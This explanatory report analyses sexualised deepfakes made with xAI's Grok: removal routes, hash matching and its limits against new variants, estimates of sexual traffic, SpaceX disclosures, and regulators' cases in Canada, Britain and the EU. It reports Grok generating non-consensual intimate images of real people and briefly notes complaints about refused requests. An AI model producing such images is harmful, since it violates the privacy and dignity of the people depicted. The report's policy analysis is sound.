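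xAI has not put the question to the test. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), a help page dated May, tells people how to report a picture from its public link, with or without an account. It promises to remove reported images that break its rules within 48 hours of a valid request, and to tell the person the outcome. The page does not mention the Act, whereas the equivalent page on X, X's *US Take It Down Act*, names it in the title. So in practice a victim can request the removal of a link-only image, but it is unsettled whether the Act would force xAI to comply. xAI's promise is also wider than the Act in one respect. It covers generated images of people in "an intimate or sexual context", which could include the bikini and underwear pictures that the Act leaves out.

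X and Grok.com have separate removal procedures. If somebody posts a Grok.com link on X, X can remove the post on request, but the picture stays on Grok.com until xAI deletes it. A victim who wants both gone should send requests to both X and xAI.

### How hash matching works

xAI uses hash matching to detect known CSAM, and the same method can find copies of intimate images of adults without anyone reporting each copy. Software converts an image into a short string of characters, called a hash, stores the hash in a database and compares it with the hash of every new upload.

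There are two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash depends on the exact data in the file, so saving the picture again at slightly lower quality produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a coarse grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the one beside it. With 64 such comparisons, a resized copy might differ from the original in three places and an unrelated picture in about 30. A platform that counted up to eight differences as a match would catch the copy and ignore the unrelated picture.

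As with CSAM, a picture that Grok has just made matches nothing in the database. If a user asks for the same woman in another pose and another room, most of the light and dark areas move, so the hashes no longer match. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* notes that hash matching is good at finding previously flagged material but that AI tools produce increasingly varied images. Harlan and colleagues add that an abuser who notices a removal can quickly make and post new variants from the same photo.

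Raising the number of permitted differences helps only a little. It might catch a second edit that keeps the same pose and background, but it might also flag the woman's original, fully clothed photo, which shares both.

The best-known database for images of adults is StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL. A victim creates a hash of the image on her own phone or computer, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with images on their services and send any match for moderation under their own rules. Harlan and colleagues list X among the partners. The victim needs a copy of the image to make a hash, so StopNCII can't help someone who has only heard that a picture exists.

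The Take It Down Act's requirement to remove "identical" copies arguably does not cover cropped ones, and the Act does not require perceptual matching. The FTC suggests, but does not require, that platforms use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing and share the images' hashes with StopNCII.

### Ofcom's measures in Britain

Britain has gone further. In its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, the regulator Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images, using a database at least as good as StopNCII's. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had until 30 September, when the measure came into force. Companies may use another method if they can show that it works equally well. Those that breach their legal duties can be fined up to 10% of global annual revenue.

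The detailed rules are in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June. They apply to services where users can generate, upload or share images, if the risk of intimate image abuse is high and the service either is mainly pornographic, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. Large services are also covered at medium risk. The word "generate" matters for Grok because it means a service isn't exempt merely for making the images itself.

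A service has to check the images it already holds within a reasonable time, and new ones before British users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. When it learns of an abusive image missing from its database, it should take reasonable steps to add the hash. One victim's successful complaint would then also stop later copies. Human moderators must review a suitable share of the matches.

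The British measure covers only content "communicated publicly". A Grok.com image probably qualifies if its link is posted publicly on X, but it may well not if only a few people have the link. The measure could therefore miss the images that are hardest to find by other means.

Ofcom's enforcement programme focuses on adult sites and messaging services, and Grok does not seem to be an early priority. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October and opened investigations into two unnamed adult services. Its investigation of X is separate. Ofcom also plans to consult by the end of the year on how its codes should reflect Britain's 48-hour removal rule.

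### An image in a closed group

Suppose a man in the United States uses Grok.com to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a realistic nude. On Monday he posts a link to the image in a private chat group with 40 members.

The members know about the image, but the colleague doesn't. xAI stores the image and presumably a record of the link, but its staff won't notice unless a classifier flags it. The chat service can't read the link if it uses end-to-end encryption. X, the regulators and the press cannot see the image.

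| Route | What it needs | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Report or legal notice to xAI | The colleague learns of the image and can identify it | Should work, if a member tells her |
| xAI's checks of social media | A public post | Nothing to find |
| A search of xAI's own servers | A classifier that recognises the image as abusive | Could work without her knowledge |
| Hash matching | An earlier copy in the database | No match, because the image is new |
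| Journalist's inquiry | A member who leaks the link | Unlikely |

On Thursday, one of the members tells her and sends her the link. He can't easily file the request for her, because xAI's form is for people who appear in the image or have authority to represent someone who does. She files it on Friday, giving her name and contact details to the company whose product made the picture. xAI then has until Sunday, so the image may have been available for six days even if the company meets its deadline.

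If the member sends only a screenshot, her request is weaker because it must help xAI locate the image and she has no web address to give. xAI could compute a perceptual hash of the screenshot and compare it with the images it stores, but neither the Act nor the company's help page explicitly requires this.

Deleting the page breaks the link for everyone in the group but doesn't remove copies that members have saved or sent on. The colleague can hash the screenshot through StopNCII, which may stop copies on X and other participating platforms. She would have to approach the chat service separately. If someone emails the picture, the email provider has no duty under the Act to remove it, because the Act excludes email. If the man responds by making a new image, she must find out that it exists and send another request, and xAI then has another 48 hours to remove it.

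## The estimate that most Grok traffic is sexual

Searching its own servers for abusive images would cost xAI money and would sometimes lead it to remove lawful adult pictures that customers had paid to make. Its willingness to search may depend on how much of its business is sexual. The only public estimate comes from two people who had recently worked at the company.

### Where the figure comes from

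Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported the estimate in The Information. *Chatbot de Elon Musk impulsionado por pornografia?* (Laranjeira, 2026) covered their story in a Portuguese business magazine on 24 June, and Engadget followed a day later. In the passage that Gruber quotes, the two employees attributed "well over half of Grok's overall traffic" to pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats "or other NSFW activity". The last phrase is open-ended, so the category could include erotic stories and sexual voice conversations as well as edited photos of real people.

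The passage doesn't give the period the estimate covers or how the employees arrived at it. They may have seen internal statistics that sort requests by topic, or they may have judged from the part of the product they worked on. Someone on the video team would see more pornography than someone working on search. If both employees relied on the same statistics, the second one's estimate adds little evidence to the first's.

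Other outlets made the estimate sound firmer. Bell (2026), in Engadget's *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, attributed it to "a new report" but wrote that NSFW uses "account for" well over half of traffic. According to the line under Laranjeira's headline, xAI is investing heavily in tools for explicit images and videos, whereas Kay and Wayt had written that xAI was pushing ahead with its visual tools in general and that Grok's looser content rules brought in much of the demand. All these articles rest on the same two people, so they don't corroborate one another. Neither Gruber nor the South Korean publisher Herald Corp, which also summarised the story, mentions a reply from xAI.

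For X, The Information gave a separate and much lower figure of about a fifth.

Some other evidence also suggests heavy sexual use of Grok. Kay and Wayt noted that many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users are pornographic, although people also go to forums to discuss what a filter has just blocked. According to Herald Corp, even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests related to pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because it costs less than the general model. The news site ForkLog, summarising The Washington Post's investigation of xAI, wrote that staff working on training data had encountered a surge of sexually explicit audio, including intimate conversations between users and Grok. Sexual use is clearly common and could plausibly exceed half of all traffic, but nobody outside the company can check whether it does.

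### What "traffic" could mean

"Traffic" might mean users, visits, requests or computing, and the sexual share can differ widely between these measures. For example, if two out of ten users made 30 sexual requests each and the other eight made five ordinary requests each, 60% of requests would be sexual, but only 20% of users would have made them.

To extend the example to the other measures, suppose the two heavy users each spread their requests over three visits and everyone else visits twice. Suppose also that every sexual request produces a short video, which takes 20 times as much computing as an ordinary text answer.

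| Measure | Sexual | Ordinary | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Visits | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Requests | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Computing, in text answers | 1,200 | 40 | 97% |

For the same ten people, "well over half" is true of computing, arguably true of requests, and false of users and visits. An engineer who keeps the servers running might well think of traffic as requests or computing. Someone reading a headline is more likely to think of people, and to conclude that most Grok users are there for pornography, which the estimate doesn't show.

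The figure could also change quickly. If the two heavy users in the example cancelled their subscriptions, the sexual share would drop to zero on every measure, while Grok would keep eight of its ten users. xAI restricted its image tools in several steps between January and June, so an estimate of traffic from before those restrictions could have been well out of date when The Information published it.

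### Sexual use and real people

NSFW use includes more than NCII. A couple writing an erotic story, an adult flirting with an invented character and a man undressing a colleague in a photo would all count as NSFW activity, but only the last is NCII. If 600 of 1,000 requests are sexual, the number that sexualise a real person without consent could, from the estimate alone, be almost anything from zero to 600.

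Some of the sexual traffic certainly involves real people who did not consent. Engineers at xAI were disturbed to see Grok generate non-consensual pornography from photos of real people, Herald Corp reported. Fontana and colleagues confirmed intimate imagery of real people in about 3% of the public image conversations they collected in February and March, but the @Grok account's public replies are a poor guide to what people do in private on Standalone Grok. The 3% also can't be subtracted from the employees' estimate of "well over half", because that estimate includes text chats, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which Grok had made an image.

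Even a very small share would be a large number of pictures. SpaceX reported in its stock market filing that xAI's models generated 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to Herald Corp. If one image in 10,000 were a sexualised picture of a real person who had not consented, there would be a million such images a month. That rate is hypothetical, and only xAI has the data to work out the real one.

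### How many people use Grok, and what they bring in

SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features for any purpose. That share is also about a fifth, but it is unrelated to The Information's figure for X.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in the version dated 1 June, defines a monthly user broadly, as anyone with an account who has interacted with Grok or X at least once in 30 days through a browser or mobile app. A person who once asked the @Grok account to check a fact counts as much as one who makes videos every night, and people who use Grok without an account aren't counted. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 117 million by "well over half" and conclude that 60 or 70 million people use Grok for sexual content, because the estimate may not be about users and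 the user count doesn't measure how much each person uses Grok.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reported that Grok's AI features had about 89 million users at the end of 2025. The number therefore rose by nearly a third in the quarter that included both the January scandal and the first restrictions. This doesn't show that the scandal attracted users, because new features, publicity of any kind and X's promotion of Grok could all have contributed. But the figures give little support to the idea that stricter rules drove large numbers of people away.

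Revenue is harder to trace to sexual use. SpaceX's AI business took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including Grok subscriptions, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that $1.6 billion of this came from cloud services, the computing capacity SpaceX supplies to other companies. That leaves about $960 million, or 12% of SpaceX's total revenue of $7.81 billion. This remainder also includes X's advertising and subscriptions, so Grok subscriptions are only part of it, and sexual content can account for only some of the Grok subscription revenue.

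Popularity doesn't guarantee a profit either. The AI business made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the same quarter. In November, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users, but that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. That user count may not include people who only make images. Grok Imagine could have the same problem, since a customer who pays a flat monthly fee and generates videos for hours may cost more than the subscription brings in. xAI would then have a financial reason to limit its heaviest users, whatever they were making.

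### What paying users complained about

The limit to paying users, which X had presented as a safeguard, also meant that refusing requests could lose xAI revenue. Blocking a free user's image request loses the company no revenue and saves some computing, but a subscriber whose requests keep failing may cancel. Much of Grok's image generation was behind a paywall by June, so many of the people whom a stricter filter annoyed were customers.

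Some of them complained to the FTC. Through a freedom of information request, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the FTC's 873 complaints that mentioned Grok, and reported on them in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, an article for Gizmodo. Many were about difficulty cancelling or limits on use, and the phrase "bait and switch" appeared often. Others objected to moderation.

A customer in Minnesota described the problem in the most detail. After a free trial, the customer turned down SuperGrok, the standard subscription, at its normal price of $30 a month, but accepted an offer of three months for $30. Some weeks later, in May 2026, Grok began blocking nearly every video request. The customer retried old requests with the same starting image and wording, and all of them failed. This is better evidence that the filters had changed than most complaints offer, because only the date was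 different. The customer didn't tell the FTC what the videos showed, so they may or may not have been sexual.

Another complainant, in Texas, wanted to make explicit deepfakes without censorship, but claimed never to want to abuse anything. The complaint is from April, when X Safety restated its ban on undressing real people, and suggests that Grok was refusing at least some requests for explicit deepfakes. A writer in New Jersey complained that Grok had refused to write scenes about a kidnapping and had lectured the writer on morality, although the story was fiction.

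One customer reported getting a full refund from a bank, which had supposedly looked into the matter and found "a mass cancellation". If many subscribers did leave over moderation, that would be good evidence of commercial pressure on xAI, but one customer's account of what a bank said can't establish that they did. Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details, and xAI didn't respond to Gizmodo's questions. The 153 complaints also don't come from a representative sample of Grok's customers, because people who are content with a filter, or have never noticed it, don't complain to a regulator about it.

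One user made the opposite complaint, alleging that Grok had produced disturbing pictures without being asked, including images of the user "with no clothes on".

### What SpaceX told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to their business, and SpaceX included Grok's Spicy mode for images and its "Unhinged" voice mode among them. It warned that such features could lead to enforcement, lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on its ability to "distribute or monetize" its products in some countries or through some partners. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin had reported for Reuters, based on a prospectus the agency reviewed, that the company might lose access to certain markets because of investigations into the imagery. SpaceX added in the June version that this had happened before.

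In a less noticed passage, SpaceX wrote that new laws could reduce the number of new customers, hurt its AI business and force it to "modify, restrict, or discontinue certain features (including less constrained modes)". This shows that the company regarded losing its permissive modes as a commercial risk worth disclosing, alongside the risk of keeping them. It doesn't prove that SpaceX expects large losses from a ban on Spicy mode, because lawyers write risk sections to cover every eventuality.

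Investors could learn from the warning about Spicy mode that the product was risky, but SpaceX did not tell them how much of Grok's use was sexual. Kay and Wayt pointed out that before the share sale, SpaceX had promoted the popularity of its AI video tools without mentioning where much of the demand came from. Gruber thought a business built on that demand might be sustainable, but that it was not the business investors believed they were buying.

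Press coverage of the filing often cited a sum of about $530 million for legal losses. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* describes it as covering probable losses "tied in part" to complaints about Grok's imagery. "In part" matters because SpaceX's accounts combine the rocket company, xAI and X, and its litigation section lists disputes over intellectual property, employment, personal injury, product liability and securities, among others. That section gives no sum for Grok and refers readers to the notes to the accounts. Neither that article nor *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*, another short summary, gives the share of the $530 million that relates to Grok.

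According to the second summary, SpaceX had set the money aside as of December 2025, which suggests that the January images account for little of it. The @Grok account posted most of its sexualised pictures after 30 December, and companies normally record losses in the year of the events that caused them. The sum is therefore a poor measure of what the January images will cost, though it could include complaints about earlier images and some from the last days of December.

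By August SpaceX had recorded a lower figure, $354 million, for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That total excludes lawsuits that the company expects to win or whose cost it can't yet estimate. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy cases, content moderation disputes and patent suits alongside the claims about sexualised deepfakes. The total may have fallen by a third because SpaceX paid some claims or revised its estimates, so the fall doesn't mean that the claims over Grok's images have become less serious.

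Even if the whole $354 million were for Grok, it would equal about five weeks of the AI business's non-cloud revenue. That is substantial, but wouldn't on its own force the company to abandon a popular product.

### Does the demand weaken moderation?

Bell suggested that the estimate helps explain why xAI has kept its permissive approach despite repeated public scandals. Some of the American states that have sued over Grok also allege that the company profited from the images.

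The argument is strongest when applied to a filter's mistakes. Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests are sexual and that three of those 60 would sexualise a real person without consent. A perfect filter would block only those three, and xAI would lose almost nothing. A cautious filter that also blocked a quarter of the other 57 would turn away about 14 lawful requests. Most of the commercial cost of protecting real people would then come from wrongly blocking pictures of invented ones. If the filter is too lax, the harm falls on the woman in the picture, who is usually not a customer, so a company that looked only at its subscriptions would choose the lax filter.

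There is some evidence that xAI did put growth first. The Washington Post reported that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, to track how long people spent talking to Grok. A factual question may take half a minute, while a role-play chat can last all evening, so the measure favours sexual companions even if nobody intends it to. The Post's article has broader sourcing than the traffic estimate. According to The Independent, the Post interviewed at least seven unnamed people who had worked at X or xAI, spoke to others who knew Musk's views, and drew on leaked documents.

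Former staff have described a similar culture in other reports. One told The Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned with the focus on NSFW content, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That can't be literally true, since the company has filters, but both described safety as a low priority. According to Herald Corp, the safety team had only about six members in late 2025 and has since shrunk. Some engineers left after managers assigned them to develop Ani, a sexualised animated companion. People who leave unhappily may exaggerate, and Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to work faster.

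However, xAI tightened its filters in 2026 while its customers were complaining about stricter filtering, so demand for sexual content evidently didn't prevent all moderation. The company also has commercial reasons to be stricter. Apple and Google can remove its apps from their stores, advertisers can leave X, and countries can block Grok. Cloud services now bring in most of the AI business's revenue, so SpaceX depends less on Grok's subscribers than the traffic estimate might suggest.

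The usual reply is that a company can sell lawful adult content and still protect real people. It could, for instance, generate sexual pictures of invented adults from text but refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photo. It would lose the customers who want deepfakes but keep most of the others. The share of NSFW demand that involves real people therefore matters more to the argument than the share of traffic that is NSFW. Effective protection would threaten the business itself if real people account for a large share of that demand, but if they account for a small share, xAI gives up little by protecting them and has no good commercial excuse for failing to.

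The fall in sexualised images on the @Grok account in mid-January supports the reply, because xAI achieved it without abandoning adult content. SpaceX still listed Spicy mode as a product in May. Reuters' tests later in January are evidence against the reply, because Grok still fulfilled two-thirds of the requests for sexualised edits of real people's photos. But this doesn't prove that adult content and protection are incompatible, because a company could refuse such requests and still generate pictures of invented adults from text.

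Rival systems refused the same requests, but that also leaves open whether a system that allows explicit images can protect people from deepfakes. Google, at least, bans explicit material altogether, so Gemini's refusals show only that a strict system can protect them. A fair test would need another company that sells adult images, blocks deepfakes and publishes its results.

xAI's handling of child abuse reports gives a rough idea of what it can do under pressure. In the April letter to the US Senate, Fernández wrote that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked useful details. By 10 January, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information, and it had rebuilt its tools so that every report from 2026 would include what the Center had asked for. If so, a company with a very small safety team fixed a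 large reporting problem within weeks. But the Center's later verdict that more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless is hard to reconcile with this account, unless it refers mainly to the older reports.

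## Regulators outside the United States

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has issued the fullest official ruling on Grok's images, but he has no power to enforce it. He opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January 2026. On 11 June he found that both had broken the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how businesses handle personal data.

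Data protection law can be used against sexual deepfakes because it protects anyone whose data a company handles, including a woman who has never used Grok. It applies to chatbots as well as social networks, so the Commissioner could examine the @Grok account, Grok on X and Standalone Grok together, which Britain's online-safety regulator could not do.

### The Canadian ruling

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada had to show that Canadian law applied to two American companies. Both had paying customers in Canada, and xAI reported about 1.3 million daily users there in February. Personal data crossed the border in both directions whenever people in Canada used the services. The Commissioner cites *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*, an earlier case about a foreign website, to support the point that a company doesn't need a physical presence in Canada for the law to apply.

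PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". The Commissioner held that a generated nude meets this definition because it appears to be about the woman it depicts, even though it reveals nothing true about her body. A credit file that wrongly records a bankruptcy is personal information for the same reason. The ruling doesn't cover Grok's pictures of invented adults, because they aren't about an identifiable individual.

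Canadian privacy law often lets a company infer consent from the circumstances. But it generally requires express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use carries a meaningful risk of significant harm. The Commissioner found that sexual deepfakes meet all three conditions. Someone who posts a holiday photo for friends does not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and the person pictured may not even have posted it.

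Neither company had asked the people depicted for consent. That alone broke the law, unless the companies could show that someone else had the duty to ask.

### Who is responsible for an image

The companies had argued that the user, not the companies, used the woman's data, and that his "personal" or "artistic" purpose required no consent under PIPEDA. If both points were right, neither the companies nor the user would have needed her consent under the Act.

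The Commissioner cited the companies' own privacy policies against them. xAI states in its policy that it collects the prompts, files and images that users enter, including any personal information about other people, and Grok's responses. X Corp. states in its policy that it collects posts and users' interactions with other people's posts. Both companies make it possible to turn this material into deepfakes with a tool that they developed, deployed and host as part of a business. The Commissioner considers that this makes them accountable for the deepfakes, regardless of who requested them.

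The Commissioner's reasoning on who collects and uses the data is convincing, because a company that tells customers it collects their uploads can hardly deny it to a regulator. The ruling also doesn't clear the user, who may have committed a crime. The Commissioner only had to decide whether the companies' own part required consent, not whether they or the user were more to blame. The companies' claim that users bear "primary responsibility" would therefore not have been a defence even if it were true.

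However, if xAI needs consent from everyone in a photo that a user uploads, it also needs consent from the guests in a wedding picture that the user wants to brighten. The Commissioner avoided this problem by confining the investigation to sexualised deepfakes. Canadian law probably also resolves it, because the required form of consent depends on how sensitive the information is, and consent inferred from the circumstances might be enough for the wedding guests. The findings don't address this, although it probably matters to other companies that offer online photo editing.

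### Why consent was not the only problem

PIPEDA separately limits companies to purposes that "a reasonable person would consider are appropriate in the circumstances". To apply this test, the Commissioner used four factors from the Canadian court case *Turner v. Telus Communications*: how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a genuine business interest, whether it could achieve the same end with less harm to privacy at a comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

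The companies said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. The Commissioner accepted that they had a genuine interest in offering an image generator, but not one that could sexualise real people without their consent. He also found they could have built robust safeguards before the launch and still let users make and edit pictures.

His claim about comparable cost is the least well supported part of the ruling. The findings give no figures for the cost of such safeguards or the number of lawful pictures they would block, and they omit the extra cost of a cautious filter to a company that sells adult images.

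To assess proportionality, he weighed the harm to the people depicted against the benefits of a service with no consent process and weak safeguards. He had ruled in an earlier case that pornography sites should have rigorous measures to ensure that everyone shown in an upload has consented. Such checks might be impractical for Grok, so he concluded that a company that can't check consent must prevent the images from being generated.

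The ruling is stricter than the companies' own terms, which, as the Commissioner noted, don't seem to forbid a user from making a sexualised deepfake of someone who has agreed to it. To comply without checking consent, a company would have to refuse even those requests.

### Missing and late assessments

In a privacy impact assessment, a company sets out, ideally before launch, how a product could harm people's privacy and what it will do about it. X Corp. assessed Aurora, the image model that Grok gained in December 2024. It didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after the model's release in July 2025 and two months after the Commissioner began investigating.

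xAI had assessed Grok as a whole but not the @Grok account, where most of the reported abuse took place. Its document did mention that someone could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. xAI therefore can't easily argue that nobody had foreseen the misuse, even if it had not foreseen the scale.

An assessment would have required X Corp. to consider, before the summer of 2025, how a model that preserved faces better would affect the people in the photos. The Commissioner argued that identifying the risks then would have limited the harm. This is plausible, although an assessment doesn't block images by itself, and a company can ignore even a thorough one.

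### Five recommendations

| What the Commissioner recommended | Deadline | The companies' response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the safeguards prove sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Create a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products | Six months | Agreed, but said such processes already existed |
| Submit to an independent audit of all three access points | Every year until the problem is resolved | Agreed |
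| Document regular, proactive monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Agreed |
| Report progress on user warnings, reporting tools and pre-release evaluations | Three months | Agreed |

The companies disagreed with the findings and said the safeguards they had added since January made a suspension unwarranted. The Commissioner called those safeguards encouraging but unproven, and classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved.

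The Commissioner wanted the generator switched off until the companies had shown that the safeguards worked. The companies wanted to keep it running and send evidence later, and they got their way because the Commissioner could only recommend. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), current law gives him no power to issue orders, and he wants Parliament to add that power along with financial penalties.

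The day before he published the findings, the Canadian government introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social media and chatbot services. It has also promised to modernise the privacy law, but the June announcement gave no date.

Canada obtained a promise of quarterly reports with information that no other outsider had been able to get. If the reports cover Standalone Grok properly, they could show how often its filters fail in ordinary use. But they are to go to the Commissioner, and the findings don't require anyone to publish the figures.

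The three-month deadline fell in September. The six-month one falls around 11 December, depending on when the companies received the report.

### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X to British users. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a social network must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, which include intimate image abuse and CSAM. It must also minimise how long such content stays up and remove it swiftly on learning of it.

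These duties require X to have adequate systems. The question is roughly whether X had considered what the @Grok account might post and had prepared for it. Ofcom doesn't have to prove that X was at fault for a particular picture, and showing that it deleted one doesn't clear X.

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within about a week of opening the case. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also planned to audit X, and Grok on X, in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Such an audit could combine controlled tests like those journalists run with a regulator's access to internal documents. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official case page, gives no results from the audit.

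The case originally also covered children's access to pornography. Ofcom found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a verified age could still open pornographic posts that X was supposed to hide from them. X changed its system as soon as Ofcom raised this. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making any findings on it and said it would concentrate on illegal content.

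On its case page, Ofcom credits the investigation with only one change at X, which concerns a fault "not directly related" to the reports about Grok. The narrower scope may help Ofcom reach a decision on the deepfakes sooner. In October it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice. X would be entitled to reply to such a notice before any final decision. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

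If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing breaches, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to use the power routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

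### Why Standalone Grok escaped

The British law was written with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind. It doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and can't generate pornography. Ofcom explained that even when the law covers a chatbot, an image the chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

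For this reason Ofcom announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Standalone Grok. Digital Policy Alert's timeline records this as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That is too broad, because Ofcom was still considering a case against xAI over age checks, under the rule that services publishing pornography must keep children out.

The Act may apply to some of these images once they are shared. A Grok.com page with a public link, like those WIRED found in June, looks much more like user-generated content than a private exchange with a chatbot does. Ofcom's February statement dealt with creating images and left open whether the Act might cover Grok.com as a host of shared ones.

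British criminal law has changed faster than the rules for companies. Since 6 February it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. The older offence covered only sharing such an image or threatening to share it. The new law applies to the person who makes the request, wherever they make it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into xAI as well as X on 3 February. It is examining how Grok was developed and deployed, whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, and whether they had built in appropriate safeguards. For Standalone Grok, this may prove the more important of the two British cases. The Canadian commissioner examined similar questions but, unlike the British office, cannot impose fines or order changes.

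### The European Commission's case

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, was early to condemn the sexual images, some of them childlike. European Newsroom quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying, "This is not spicy. This is illegal. This is appalling." On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into X.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create for society, and to report on this every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle also studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X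 should have assessed. X may argue instead that Grok is a separate product from another company.

The argument is very strong for the @Grok account, which posts its pictures on X, and for the chat function built into X. It is weaker for someone who uses the standalone app and never opens X, although the "Edit Image" button closely linked X and Grok.com.

X discussed child sexual abuse material in its reports but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that the reports addressed the protection of minors mostly through age checks and limits on what minors could see. Age checks do not protect a girl whose photo an adult uploads. xAI had made a similar mistake in its own assessment when it rated occasional sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, and like X it had considered the people who might use the service more carefully than those who might appear in its pictures.

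Vergnolle overstates one part of the case when she writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That number is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children, some of which may not have been illegal. The case against X's risk reports doesn't depend on the exact number.

Vergnolle's article of 3 December still treated the investigation as undecided. Before it can fine X, the Commission has to send preliminary findings, let the company see the file and reply in writing, and consult a board of national regulators. The maximum fine is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. This process can be slow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published the same day as Vergnolle's article, announced preliminary findings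 in a case about scam advertisements more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings.

The Commission already fined X €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation. That fine was partly for misleading blue checkmarks and did not concern sexual images. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A fine over Grok would probably meet the same resistance, so the Commission has a reason to prepare its case carefully, but the delay does little to help the women in the pictures. The law also allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases before finishing an investigation.

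### Ireland and France

X runs its European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission has the leading role under the EU's data protection law. On 17 February it opened an inquiry into X's handling of Europeans' personal data, including children's, in sexualised images made with Grok. Like the Canadian commissioner, it can treat the woman in the picture as having rights of her own, whether or not she uses X. But it can also fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop processing data unlawfully.

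The French proceedings are criminal. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when they added Grok's sexual deepfakes to the case. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices, and they summoned Musk for a voluntary interview in April. Le Monde reported on 21 March, in an article Vergnolle links to, that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

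If prosecutors proved that, it would undermine the companies' statement to the Canadian commissioner that they never intended Grok to make such images. But it would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor, unlike a data protection regulator, needs evidence of what Musk knew and wanted. His bikini picture of himself drew attention to the trend, but he could have shared it as a joke to get attention without planning for others to undress strangers.

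### The new European ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited nudification tools since 2 December 2026. The Commission at first doubted that the ban was necessary. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already sufficient to ensure some compliance. Parliament and the member states nevertheless agreed on the ban on 7 May, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July.

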